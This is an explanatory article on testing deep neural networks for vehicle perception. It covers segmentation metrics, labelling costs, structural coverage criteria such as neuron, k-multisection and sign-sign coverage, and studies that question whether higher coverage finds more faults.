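# Testing deep neural networks for vehicles: from image classification to semantic segmentation

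## What does it mean to test a neural network, and what changes when it labels every pixel?

Testing a neural network means running it on chosen inputs and looking for outputs that differ from what the task requires. A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from layers of simple units, whose numerical settings are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Vehicles use these networks to interpret camera images. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, and an object detector draws a labelled box around each object. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, vehicle or person, to every pixel. Researchers developed most testing methods on classifiers, which differ from segmentation networks in ways that affect testing.

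### How a classifier turns an image into a label

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and another learned number called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same input, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

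Networks for images have mostly used convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position. Stanford CS231n's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* give a worked example for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel with three colour values. Twelve filters turn the picture into twelve maps of 32 by 32 activations. A pooling layer halves the width and height, which leaves twelve maps of 16 by 16. Every neuron in the last layer receives all of these numbers, and the layer computes ten scores, one for each category. The category with the highest score is the label. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the scores match the labels of the training images more closely.

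A filter five pixels wide and five high has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and a bias, and it applies the same 76 numbers at every position. Neurons can therefore be counted in more than one way, and any test measure that relies on the count has to specify which. Stanford CS231n treats each entry of a map as the output of a separate neuron that shares its weights with the others in that map, so the first layer of the example has 32 × 32 × 12 = 12,288 neurons. Counting each filter as one neuron gives 12.

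### How a segmentation network labels every pixel

*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) showed how to turn a classifier into a segmentation network. The last layers of a classifier discard position. Long and colleagues treated those layers as very large filters and slid them across a bigger image. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, computes one set of class scores for a 227 by 227 pixel image. The converted version computes a 10 by 10 grid of these sets for a 500 by 500 pixel image.

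Such a grid is far coarser than the image because the earlier layers have shrunk the picture. In the converted networks, neighbouring grid positions lay 32 pixels apart. A final step, called upsampling, enlarges the grid to image size by computing the scores in between from the nearest grid positions. The rule for this can be fixed or learned. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces a layer for it, the transposed convolution, which reverses the shrinking. Deep layers carry most of the information about what is in the picture, so Long and colleagues also added direct links from earlier layers, whose finer maps carry more information about where it is.

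*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of this type that Hyundai Motor Company trained for driving. Its internal map has 64 by 42 positions, each with its own list of learned features. The network computes class scores at each of these 2,688 positions, upsamples the scores to 512 by 336 pixels, and labels each pixel with its highest-scoring class. The 172,032 pixel labels therefore come from 2,688 sets of scores, one for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Because no pixel has a set of activations to itself, a tester who wants to inspect the activations behind one pixel has to choose a rule for matching pixels to positions on the smaller map.

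### Why the tests of ordinary software do not carry over directly

A hand-written braking routine makes its decisions through branches, such as "if the gap is shorter than a set distance, brake". A tester can read the branches, write inputs that trigger each one, and compare the results with a specification.

A DNN's decisions depend on its weights. The code runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park executes practically all of it. Line coverage and branch coverage, the usual measures of how much of a program the tests have run, are therefore almost useless. Testers also can't trace a failed test to a faulty line. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), locates possible bugs in the training data, the training program and the underlying software library. The usual remedy for poor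 performance is more training, which can change the output on images that the network previously handled correctly.

A neural network rarely has a full specification, because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. The training examples serve as the definition instead, so its quality depends on how well they were chosen.

Testing also requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output for a test input is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues give the example of a program that squares its input, where the rule "output equals input times input" is enough to check every possible test. Vision networks face the oracle problem because no such rule exists for a new photograph of a street, and its correct labels are unknown until someone labels it.

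Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. In computer vision, the term means only the label that testers take as correct, usually drawn by people and sometimes supplied by a simulator. Human annotators don't always agree on that label. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, had different annotators label the same 30 street images under the same quality control, and the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels. Excluding pixels that an annotator had marked as unclear raised agreement to 98%. On a two-megapixel image, 4% is about 80,000 pixels where a network could contradict the ground truth and a second careful annotator might agree with the network.

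### Finding inputs, judging outputs and knowing when to stop

A tester therefore has to find inputs, judge the outputs, and decide when there are enough tests. Progress on one of these tasks doesn't necessarily help with the others. Barr and colleagues observe that decades of research on generating test inputs did nothing to help check the resulting outputs. A tool that alters photographs can make 100,000 new images overnight, but the tester still needs a way to judge the network's answer for each one.

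Testers can partly avoid the need for new labels by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, if a tester darkens a picture slightly, every pixel should keep its class. But this rule only catches inconsistency, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for road in both versions passes.

For the third job, the simplest practice is to keep some labelled images out of training and count. If *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's label for image *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is the correct one, and there are *m* test images, then

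accuracy = (number of images with *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *m*.

This estimates how often the network will be right on future images, provided that they resemble the test images. That condition matters a lot for driving. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out heavy rain and snow when they recorded their street scenes, so a high score on those scenes doesn't show how well a network works in snow, however many of them the tester uses.

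This has led to interest in test adequacy criteria, which are rules or numbers that express how thorough a set of tests is. Some count the internal states that the tests have reached. Others measure how far the test images lie from the training data. A third kind uses mutation, in which the tester deliberately damages copies of the network and counts how many the tests can tell apart from the original. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) put several of these measures into one software tool, because practitioners found the existing prototypes hard to use, as they were awkward to install and compare. They also mention that an adequacy measure may help companies choose which images to label, since companies often hold large pools of unlabelled images and can afford to label only a few.

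Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies that use such measures to analyse, generate or select tests. Three image collections dominate those studies, and a fourth serves for street segmentation:

- MNIST holds small grey images of single handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. It appears in 64 of the 89 studies.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. It appears in 48.
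- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 categories. It appears in 25.
- Cityscapes holds street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, with labels for individual pixels. The Cityscapes project's overview describes daytime scenes in good or medium weather.

The networks in these studies are also modest. LeNet, an early and very small convolutional classifier, appears in 50 of them. Researchers have given little attention to newer designs such as transformers. Much of what they know about testing DNNs therefore comes from images a few dozen pixels wide, each showing one object and having one correct label.

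### What changes for segmentation

The Hyundai network labels 172,032 pixels in each image, but these labels are far from independent tests. Neighbouring pixels mostly show the same object, and their labels depend on the same few positions of the internal map, so missing one car produces thousands of wrong pixels together. The tester has to decide whether to treat a pixel, an object or a whole image as the unit under test, a choice that hardly arises with MNIST.

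An output can also be partly right. The standard score for this is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it divides the pixels that lie in both the prediction and the ground truth by the pixels that lie in either:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the network correctly assigned to the class, FP (false positives) the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) the number of the class's pixels it missed. Suppose the ground truth marks 100 pixels as vehicle, and the network predicts vehicle at 80 pixels, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40, so the IoU is 60/(60 + 20 + 40) = 0.5. The network found 60% of the vehicle, and 75% of its vehicle pixels were right. The IoU is lower than either figure because it counts both kinds of error. A network's mean IoU is its average IoU over all classes. Cordts and colleagues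 add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before they divide, so the score for "person" doesn't show how well the network labelled any one person.

A tester must set a threshold before an IoU of 0.5 counts as a pass or a fail. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) first defines a pass as an exact match between the network's output and the expected output. In the paper's experiments, an output passes if it differs from the expected one by less than a small tolerance. Requiring an exact match would be unrealistic, because even two human annotators do not label an image identically.

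The coarse internal map alone lowers the score somewhat. Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels of their images, enlarged them again and scored the result against the originals. At a factor of 8, the reduction in Hyundai's network, the mean IoU was 90.7%; at a factor of 32 it was 75.4%. A network that upsamples scores before picking the labels can exceed these figures, because it can place a border between two grid positions. Still, a tester should expect many errors along the edges of objects that the network has recognised correctly.

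The classes in Cityscapes are very unequal in size, unlike those in MNIST, which has roughly as many sevens as threes. According to the counts in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), road takes up 36.6% of all Cityscapes pixels and people 1.26%, although people appear in 78.5% of the images. Traffic lights appear in more than half of the images but make up only 0.19% of the pixels. A network that never labelled anything "person" could still be right on more than 98% of pixels. Its IoU for people would be zero, which is the main reason to prefer IoU to a plain count of correct pixels. But Cityscapes averages IoU over 19 classes, so missing one class completely lowers the mean by at most about five points.

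Labels for segmentation also take far longer to produce. A person can label an image for a classifier by entering a word, but segmentation requires them to colour in every region. The Cityscapes annotators drew outlines from the back of the scene to the front, which took more than 90 minutes per image on average, including quality control. At that rate, the 5,000 finely labelled images took at least 7,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The 90-minute figure dates from 2016 and applies to hand-drawn polygons, but Woodlief and colleagues still relied on it in 2022 to argue that manual test suites tend to be small. Hyundai keeps its own labelling costs confidential.

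Cordts and colleagues also had 20,000 images labelled coarsely, in under seven minutes each, and these labels worked tolerably for training. A network trained on 500 fine images, which took about 750 hours to label, reached a mean IoU of 58.3%. The same design reached 58.0% with the 20,000 coarse images, which took about 1,300 hours, and 65.3% with 3,475 fine ones. Coarse labels are less suitable for testing because they cover only about two thirds of the pixels. They leave out the borders of objects and anything small or distant, such as a pedestrian far down the road, where a tester most needs to know the right answer. Fine labelling produces fewer than 670 test images in 1,000 hours of work.

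## How is coverage of a neural network defined and computed?

When each test image takes an hour and a half to label, a tester would like to know beforehand whether an image will test anything new. One way to judge this is structural coverage, which measures which internal states of the network the tests have reached. It needs no labels, because activations depend only on the image and the weights. Most of the coverage criteria are adapted from ordinary software testing.

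### Coverage of ordinary programs

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. A statement that no test executes could contain any fault without making a test fail, so low coverage is a definite sign of a gap in the tests. High coverage is weaker evidence, since a faulty statement can still give the right result on the tested inputs. Decision coverage also requires every branching decision to come out both true and false.

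Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. Suppose a routine brakes if the gap is short or a person is ahead, and the car is moving. The whole expression is the decision, and its three parts are the conditions. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests are enough, as Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, show for an expression of the same form:

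| Test | Gap short | Person ahead | Car moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Together, tests 1 and 2 make each condition, and the decision, both true and false. A routine that did not check for people would still pass both, but it would fail test 4, which differs from test 3 only in the person ahead. Similarly, tests 2 and 3 differ only in the gap, and tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether the car is moving. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions.

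Safety-critical software in airliners must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports that many developers in an industry survey thought the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also lists ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, among the standards that prescribe such techniques. These requirements are partly why researchers looked for a version of MC/DC that works on neural networks.

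### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) introduced the first coverage criterion for DNNs, as part of a tool for generating tests. It treats a neuron as the counterpart of a program statement, since each transforms the results of earlier ones and passes them on. A neuron is covered if at least one test drives its activation above a threshold *t*.

Let *N* be the set of neurons, *T* the set of tests, and φ(*x*, *n*) the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*. Vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. Then

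neuron coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : φ(*x*, *n*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|.

The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" instead of "for at least one", which would make coverage fall as tests are added. The paper's text describes the version above, which later papers also use.

The criterion assumes that each neuron detects its own feature of the input. If no test activates a neuron, the network's handling of that feature remains untested, and faults in it stay hidden. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. It might mistake a clown's face for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active, and random tests would rarely include a red nose. The example also shows a limit of the definition, because an ordinary face and a red car would activate the two neurons separately, and both would count as covered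 even though no test had activated them together.

Neuron coverage takes the least computation of the structural criteria. It doesn't use the training data. Each test requires one run of the network and a comparison of each neuron's output with a threshold, and the only record kept is whether each neuron has exceeded it. When Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%, while line coverage was 100% in every case.

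Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports results for LeNet-1, the smallest of its three LeNet classifiers, on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Neuron coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0, 61.9% with 0.2 and 23.8% with 0.75. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of these thresholds.

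A single threshold is also hard to apply across layers, because some layers produce much larger numbers than others. For networks where this happens, Pei and colleagues rescale the activations of each layer to lie between 0 and 1:

scaled activation = (activation − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum).

Rescaling uses the minimum and maximum activation among a layer's neurons for one input. The most active neuron in a layer therefore always scores 1, however weak its raw activation, and a neuron's score can change because another neuron in the layer became more active. Two tools that both report "neuron coverage at 0.75" may measure different things if only one rescales.

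### Dividing up a neuron's training range

Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold and one a hundred times larger as the same state. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer criteria that use the training data as a reference. The tester runs all the training images through the network and records the smallest and largest activation of each neuron *n*, called low*ₙ* and high*ₙ*. The range between them is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is the corner-case region.

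This preparation happens once per trained network. It takes 60,000 runs for MNIST and more than 1.4 million for ImageNet, but only two numbers per neuron need to be stored. Ma and colleagues would have preferred to use each neuron's full distribution of activations, but they used the two extremes because the distribution would take too much computation for a network of practical size. As a result, one odd training image can stretch the range. A tester also needs the training images, which a company that buys a network from a supplier may not have.

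**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides the range of every neuron into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|).

The assumption is that different levels of activation correspond to different behaviours of the network, so faults can go undetected if the tests miss part of a neuron's normal range. For an ordinary test, each neuron's activation falls into exactly one section. As *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost all single tests therefore have the same k-multisection coverage, 1/*k*. A tester can use the score to see what an image adds to a set, but not to rank images individually.

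A set of *m* tests can therefore reach at most *m* of a neuron's *k* sections. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet test images with *k* set to 10,000, so coverage could not have exceeded 50% with any choice of images. It was 13.5% for the classifier VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50. With *k* set to 1,000, the same images covered 32.2% and 43.0%. The computation is simple, but the record of which sections were reached grows with *k*. ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons by Ma and colleagues' count, so 10,000 sections per neuron make about 941 million entries.

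**Neuron boundary coverage** deals with the corner-case region. Let *U* be the set of neurons that at least one test drives above high*ₙ*, and *L* the set that at least one test drives below low*ₙ*. Each neuron has two corner regions, so

boundary coverage = (|*U*| + |*L*|) / (2 × |*N*|).

**Strong neuron activation coverage** uses only the upper region:

strong activation coverage = |*U*| / |*N*|.

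Both criteria assume that faults can occur when neuron activations fall outside the range seen in training. The training images score zero on both because they define that range, and test images that closely resemble them will score little more. One criterion covers only activations above the range because research on interpreting networks suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful information about what a network has learned. Once the ranges are known, each test requires one or two comparisons per neuron.

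To see how the criteria differ, suppose that a neuron's activations on the training images range from 0 to 10, that *k* is 5, and that four tests produce activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12.

- With a threshold of 2, neuron coverage counts the neuron as covered, since three of the tests exceed the threshold and one would have been enough.
- The five sections are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. The value 1 falls in the first, 3 and 3.5 both fall in the second, and 12 lies outside the range. The tests reach two sections out of five, so k-multisection coverage is 2/5.
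- The value 12 reaches the upper corner region, and no test reaches the lower one. Boundary coverage is 1/2.
- Strong activation coverage is 1/1.

For a whole network, the tester adds up the numerators and the denominators over all neurons. Coverage does not measure whether the outputs were right. Removing the test that gave 3.5 would leave all four figures unchanged, even if that image was the only one the network mislabelled.

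The boundary score of 1/2 may also be the highest this neuron can reach. If the neuron uses ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, its activation can never fall below 0, so the lower region is empty. A network that contains such neurons cannot reach 100% boundary coverage, no matter how many tests the tester adds.

Ma and colleagues also tried moving the boundaries outwards by half a standard deviation or a full one, which requires recording each neuron's standard deviation during the training runs. On LeNet-1, strong activation coverage of the MNIST test images fell from 38.5% to 23.1% with the smaller shift and 17.3% with the larger. Usman and colleagues report only 0.87% for the same criterion, kind of network and test images. Differences in the trained weights and measuring software probably explain most of this gap. A target such as "at least 30% strong activation coverage" would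 mean little unless it also specified the weights and the software.

### The most active neurons in each layer

Two further criteria in *DeepGauge* compare neurons with their neighbours, and so require neither a threshold nor the training data. For an input *x*, let top*ₖ*(*x*, *i*) be the *k* neurons with the highest activations in layer *i*. **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that have been among the top *k* of their layer at least once:

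top-k coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *n* ∈ top*ₖ*(*x*, *i*) for some *x* ∈ *T* and some layer *i*}| / |*N*|.

Here *k* is a number of neurons, usually 1, 2 or 3, and is unrelated to the *k* sections above. The assumption is that the most active neurons of a layer determine most of what the network does with an input, and that neurons in the same layer play similar roles. A thorough test set should then make many different neurons rank among the *k* most active in their layer. Computing this coverage requires running the network once per test and finding the *k* largest values in each layer.

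**Top-k neuron patterns** record which neurons were at the top in all layers at once. If a network has *l* layers, each test yields one pattern, and the score is the number of different patterns:

top-k patterns = |{(top*ₖ*(*x*, 1), …, top*ₖ*(*x*, *l*)) : *x* ∈ *T*}|.

Each pattern is meant to represent a different way of using the network, somewhat like a path through a program. The score is a count of patterns rather than a percentage, because nobody knows how many of the conceivable patterns can occur, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. On LeNet-1, the 10,000 MNIST test images produced 76 patterns with *k* = 1 and 3,716 with *k* = 3. On VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 ImageNet images produced 4,999 patterns even with *k* = 1, so for networks of that size the score is little more than a count of the images.

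### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

All the criteria so far record where activations end up, and none records how a change in one neuron affects another. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC for this purpose. They treat each neuron as a decision, and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum, before ReLU, is zero or more, and negative otherwise. In the simplest form, two tests cover a pair of neurons if they satisfy one of these rows:

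| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value (VV) | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |

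For each criterion,

coverage = (neuron pairs that some two tests in *T* cover) / (all neuron pairs in adjacent layers).

The sign-sign version is closest to the original MC/DC. The other three account for the fact that activations are numbers, so a neuron can have a large effect without switching on or off. The tester has to define how large a change must be to count as a "change of value". In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to double for SV and to grow fivefold for VV, and they set no minimum for the condition neuron. They acknowledge that these choices were experimental.

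The assumption is that deeper neurons combine simpler features into more complex ones, so tests should exercise the effect of each simpler feature on each complex one. The authors were particularly concerned about adversarial examples, in which a change too small for a person to notice alters the label the network gives an image. They expected tests that provoke abrupt changes between adjacent layers to help find such cases.

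One of their examples shows that the analogy with MC/DC is loose. A decision neuron has three condition neurons with weights 2, −7 and 1. The condition neurons' sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 on the first test and −1, 2 and −1 on the second. Zero counts as positive, so only the first condition neuron changes sign. After ReLU, the decision neuron's sum is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on the first test and −7 × 2 = −14 on the second. Its sign also changes, so the two tests cover the pair of the first condition neuron and the decision neuron, even though the second condition neuron made the decision neuron's sum negative.

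But the first condition neuron did not cause the change. If it alone had switched off, the sum would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The −14 comes entirely from the second condition neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. In the braking routine, tests 3 and 4 prove that the person ahead matters, because nothing else differs between them. Sign-sign coverage allows every other neuron in the layer to change its value, so meeting it doesn't prove that the condition neuron caused the change.

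These criteria require no training data, unless the tester uses it to set the value thresholds, but they take much more computation than the others. If layer *i* has *sᵢ* neurons, the number of neuron pairs is the sum of *sᵢ* × *sᵢ₊₁* over all adjacent layers. One of the MNIST networks that Sun and colleagues tested has four hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. These layers contain 260 neurons to cover for neuron coverage and 12,793 pairs to cover for sign-sign coverage. The tester also has to compare the tests two at a time, and 10,000 images form almost 50 million pairs.

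Creating tests for specific neuron pairs takes even longer. On a laptop, the optimisation program took between 0.58 and 0.91 seconds per call to search for a suitable input for this network, which classifies small greyscale images of digits. One call for each of the 12,793 pairs would take more than two and a half hours. Limiting the conditions of each decision neuron to the ten with the largest weights gave similar coverage. For VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, neurons were grouped into sets and 2,000 pairs of sets were sampled.

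Full sign-sign coverage is much harder to reach than full neuron coverage. One criterion is weaker than another if every test set that fully satisfies the second also fully satisfies the first. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is weaker than sign-sign coverage because a neuron that changes sign between two tests must have been active in one of them. Usman and colleagues tested LeNet-5, a digit classifier, on the MNIST test images and measured 96.1% neuron coverage at threshold zero and 10.6% sign-sign coverage.

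### Combinations and paths

Combinatorial coverage addresses the red-nose problem directly, by counting which neurons in a layer have been active together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, took the idea from the testing of configurable software, where most faults arise from interactions between only a few parameters. They assume that the same holds for neurons. Each neuron is either on (above zero) or off, so a group of *t* neurons has 2*ᵗ* possible on/off configurations. If Θ is the set of all groups of *t* neurons in a layer, there are two ways to score a test set:

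sparse coverage = (groups for which the tests produce every configuration) / |Θ|

dense coverage = (configurations that the tests produce, added up over all groups) / (2*ᵗ* × |Θ|).

Their example is a layer of four neurons and four tests, which produce the states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The layer contains six pairs of neurons. For four of the pairs, the tests produce all of 00, 01, 10 and 11. For the other two, the first and third neurons and the second and fourth, they produce only 00 and 11. Sparse coverage is therefore 4/6, or about 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or about 83%. The last test alone would give 100% neuron coverage.

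Neither score uses the training data. The amount of work depends on the size of the groups. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs with about two million configurations, and 166 million groups of three with about 1.3 billion configurations. In a large layer, testing is therefore practical for pairs but hardly for larger groups.

Path coverage follows activity from layer to layer, as a software tester might follow a program's execution. In the strictest version, which Sun and colleagues discuss as safety coverage, a path is the on/off state of every neuron in the network. The network with 260 hidden neurons could have up to 2²⁶⁰ such states, although many of them can't occur. Achieving full coverage is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known.

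Practical versions reduce the number of paths. Guo and colleagues describe a criterion called DeepPath, which counts the on/off sequences that the tests trigger in short chains of neurons across successive layers. In the same small network, chains of three hidden neurons already have about 4.5 million possible sequences. The assumption is that a fault may depend on a particular sequence of features, so tests that activate each neuron separately may miss it.

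Neuron path coverage, another criterion in their survey, considers only the neurons that matter most for a decision. It finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from an output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. Connecting the neurons that contributed most in each layer gives a "critical decision path". One version counts how many of these paths the tests exercise, and the other measures how fully the tests cover the activations along each path. Both require the training data and an extra backward calculation. Guo and colleagues do not classify either version as directly applicable to both classification and regression, the prediction of a number such as a steering angle.

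Almost all of these criteria also require the tester to choose a setting, such as a threshold, a number of sections or a path length. Of the criteria that Guo and colleagues list for ordinary layered networks, only three have no such setting: boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and NeuraL Coverage, a 2023 criterion based on how activations in a layer vary together.

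## Does higher coverage mean better testing?

Coverage is useful to a tester if image sets that score higher also reveal more of a network's faults. Neuron coverage sometimes reaches its maximum after a handful of images, so it can't distinguish a thorough set from a poor one. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran the DeepXplore code on LeNet-1 with a threshold of zero, and two images activated every neuron. After coverage had reached 100%, they still found many images that the network handled wrongly. They also credit Sun and colleagues with showing that 25 random images can bring neuron coverage close to 100%.

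Raising the threshold delays saturation, as the LeNet-1 figures from Usman and colleagues showed, but it doesn't improve the images. Sekhon and Fleming proposed a stricter criterion instead. It takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and checks whether the tests produce every on/off combination of each pair among the three. Across three LeNet classifiers, 550 generated images averaged 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% on the stricter criterion. The classifiers disagreed on 483 of those images, and Sekhon and Fleming counted each disagreement as a fault. The stricter criterion leaves more combinations for further tests to cover, but it's harder to say whether covering them would find faults, because the program that generated the images was searching for disagreement as well as coverage.

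### Why adversarial images are weak evidence

The same difficulty affects much of the early evidence for coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Ma and colleagues evaluated the DeepGauge criteria by adding adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. Coverage rose on most of the criteria. Because adversarial examples make a network fail, coverage seemed to increase with a test set's ability to find faults.

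An attack program changes an image's pixels until the network gives a wrong label. The same change can push activations to unusual values, which some criteria count as new coverage. Because the attack causes both the error and the extra coverage, finding them together doesn't show that a tester who raises coverage in another way, such as by photographing more streets, will find more errors. A natural fault also doesn't have to raise coverage. A network could miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk while every activation stays within its training range, and boundary coverage would not change.

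*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) made this objection early. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space of activations that the criteria define, whereas natural images were very sparse there. The paper concluded that earlier studies had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, rather than because they achieved high coverage.

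In a control experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) raised coverage without causing any new errors. They altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the way an attack would, but kept only changes that left the network's prediction the same. With one attack method, these images raised the boundary coverage of the classifier ResNet-50 by 3.33 percentage points over what the training images had reached. The full set of 10,000 unaltered test images added nothing. With another attack method, the altered images added nothing either, so the effect depends on the attack.

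The answer also depends on the coverage criterion. When Yuan and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on successful adversarial examples made from training images, boundary coverage rose by 3.9 or 13.8 points, depending on the attack. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by only 0.9 or 1.4 points, less than the 2.2 points that ordinary test images added. Someone who looked only at neuron coverage would have concluded that the adversarial examples were weaker tests than the ordinary images, even though they caused the network to make errors.

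### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues took a more direct approach. They made a program raise neuron coverage deliberately and measured what happened to the test images. They started from two standard attacks. Carlini-Wagner (CW) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. To each they added a regulariser, an extra term that rewards the program for spreading activity across a layer. For CW, the program looks for the pixel change *δ* that minimises

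*α* · *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + ‖*δ*‖ + *λ* · Σ*ₗ* *D*(out*ₗ*(*x* + *δ*), *U*).

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *h*(*x* + *δ*) the network's output for the changed image. The term *L* is small when the attack succeeds, *α* sets its weight, and ‖*δ*‖ is the largest change to any pixel. In the last term, the regulariser, *D* measures how far the activations in layer *l* are from the uniform distribution *U*, in which all neurons are equally active. The regulariser therefore penalises a layer with a few very active neurons and many idle ones, and *λ*, which ranged from 0 to 100,000, sets the weight of this penalty.

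The experiment used eight networks: four small MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 500,000 neurons each, and two networks that predict a steering angle from a road image. It used 2,095 test sets, each generated from 100 images. With a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the altered images raised that figure by about a sixth. The regulariser was less reliable at high thresholds because it pulls all neurons towards the average. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage fell on average for both steering networks.

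Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether coverage rose together with three desirable qualities. Defect detection was the share of images that the network got wrong. For naturalness they used two established scores, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is high when an image-recognition network assigns each picture clearly to one class and the set contains many classes. FID measures how far the altered images are from the originals in the features that such a network extracts, so a lower FID means more natural images. The last quality was the balance of the network's predictions:

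balance = −Σ*c* *pc* log *pc* / log *C*,

where *pc* is the share of images that the network assigns to class *c*, and *C* is the number of classes. The balance is 1 if the network predicts every class equally often and 0 if it gives every image the same label.

There were 64 comparisons for each quality, across different networks, attacks, thresholds and, for naturalness, both scores. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly, and −1 means that they move in perfectly opposite directions. The authors called any correlation beyond 0.7 in either direction strong.

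| Quality of the test set | Strong correlation in the desired direction | Any correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Neuron coverage was a very poor predictor of how many errors a test set would reveal. Averaged over the networks, seven of its eight correlations with defect detection lay within 0.1 of zero, and the eighth was −0.38. These results are too weak to support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. The attacks' success rate fell from 65% without the regulariser to 35% at its highest weight, but a program will often do worse on its original goal when it has to pursue an additional one, whatever the additional goal is.

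The evidence on naturalness is stronger. FID rose with coverage in 24 of 32 comparisons, and for one steering network the correlation reached 0.97. But more than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant, partly because that attack limits how far an image can change. The researchers also examined images that DeepXplore and DeepTest, another test generator, had generated using neuron coverage as a guide. Many of the driving scenes were completely white but still had the original steering angle as the correct answer.

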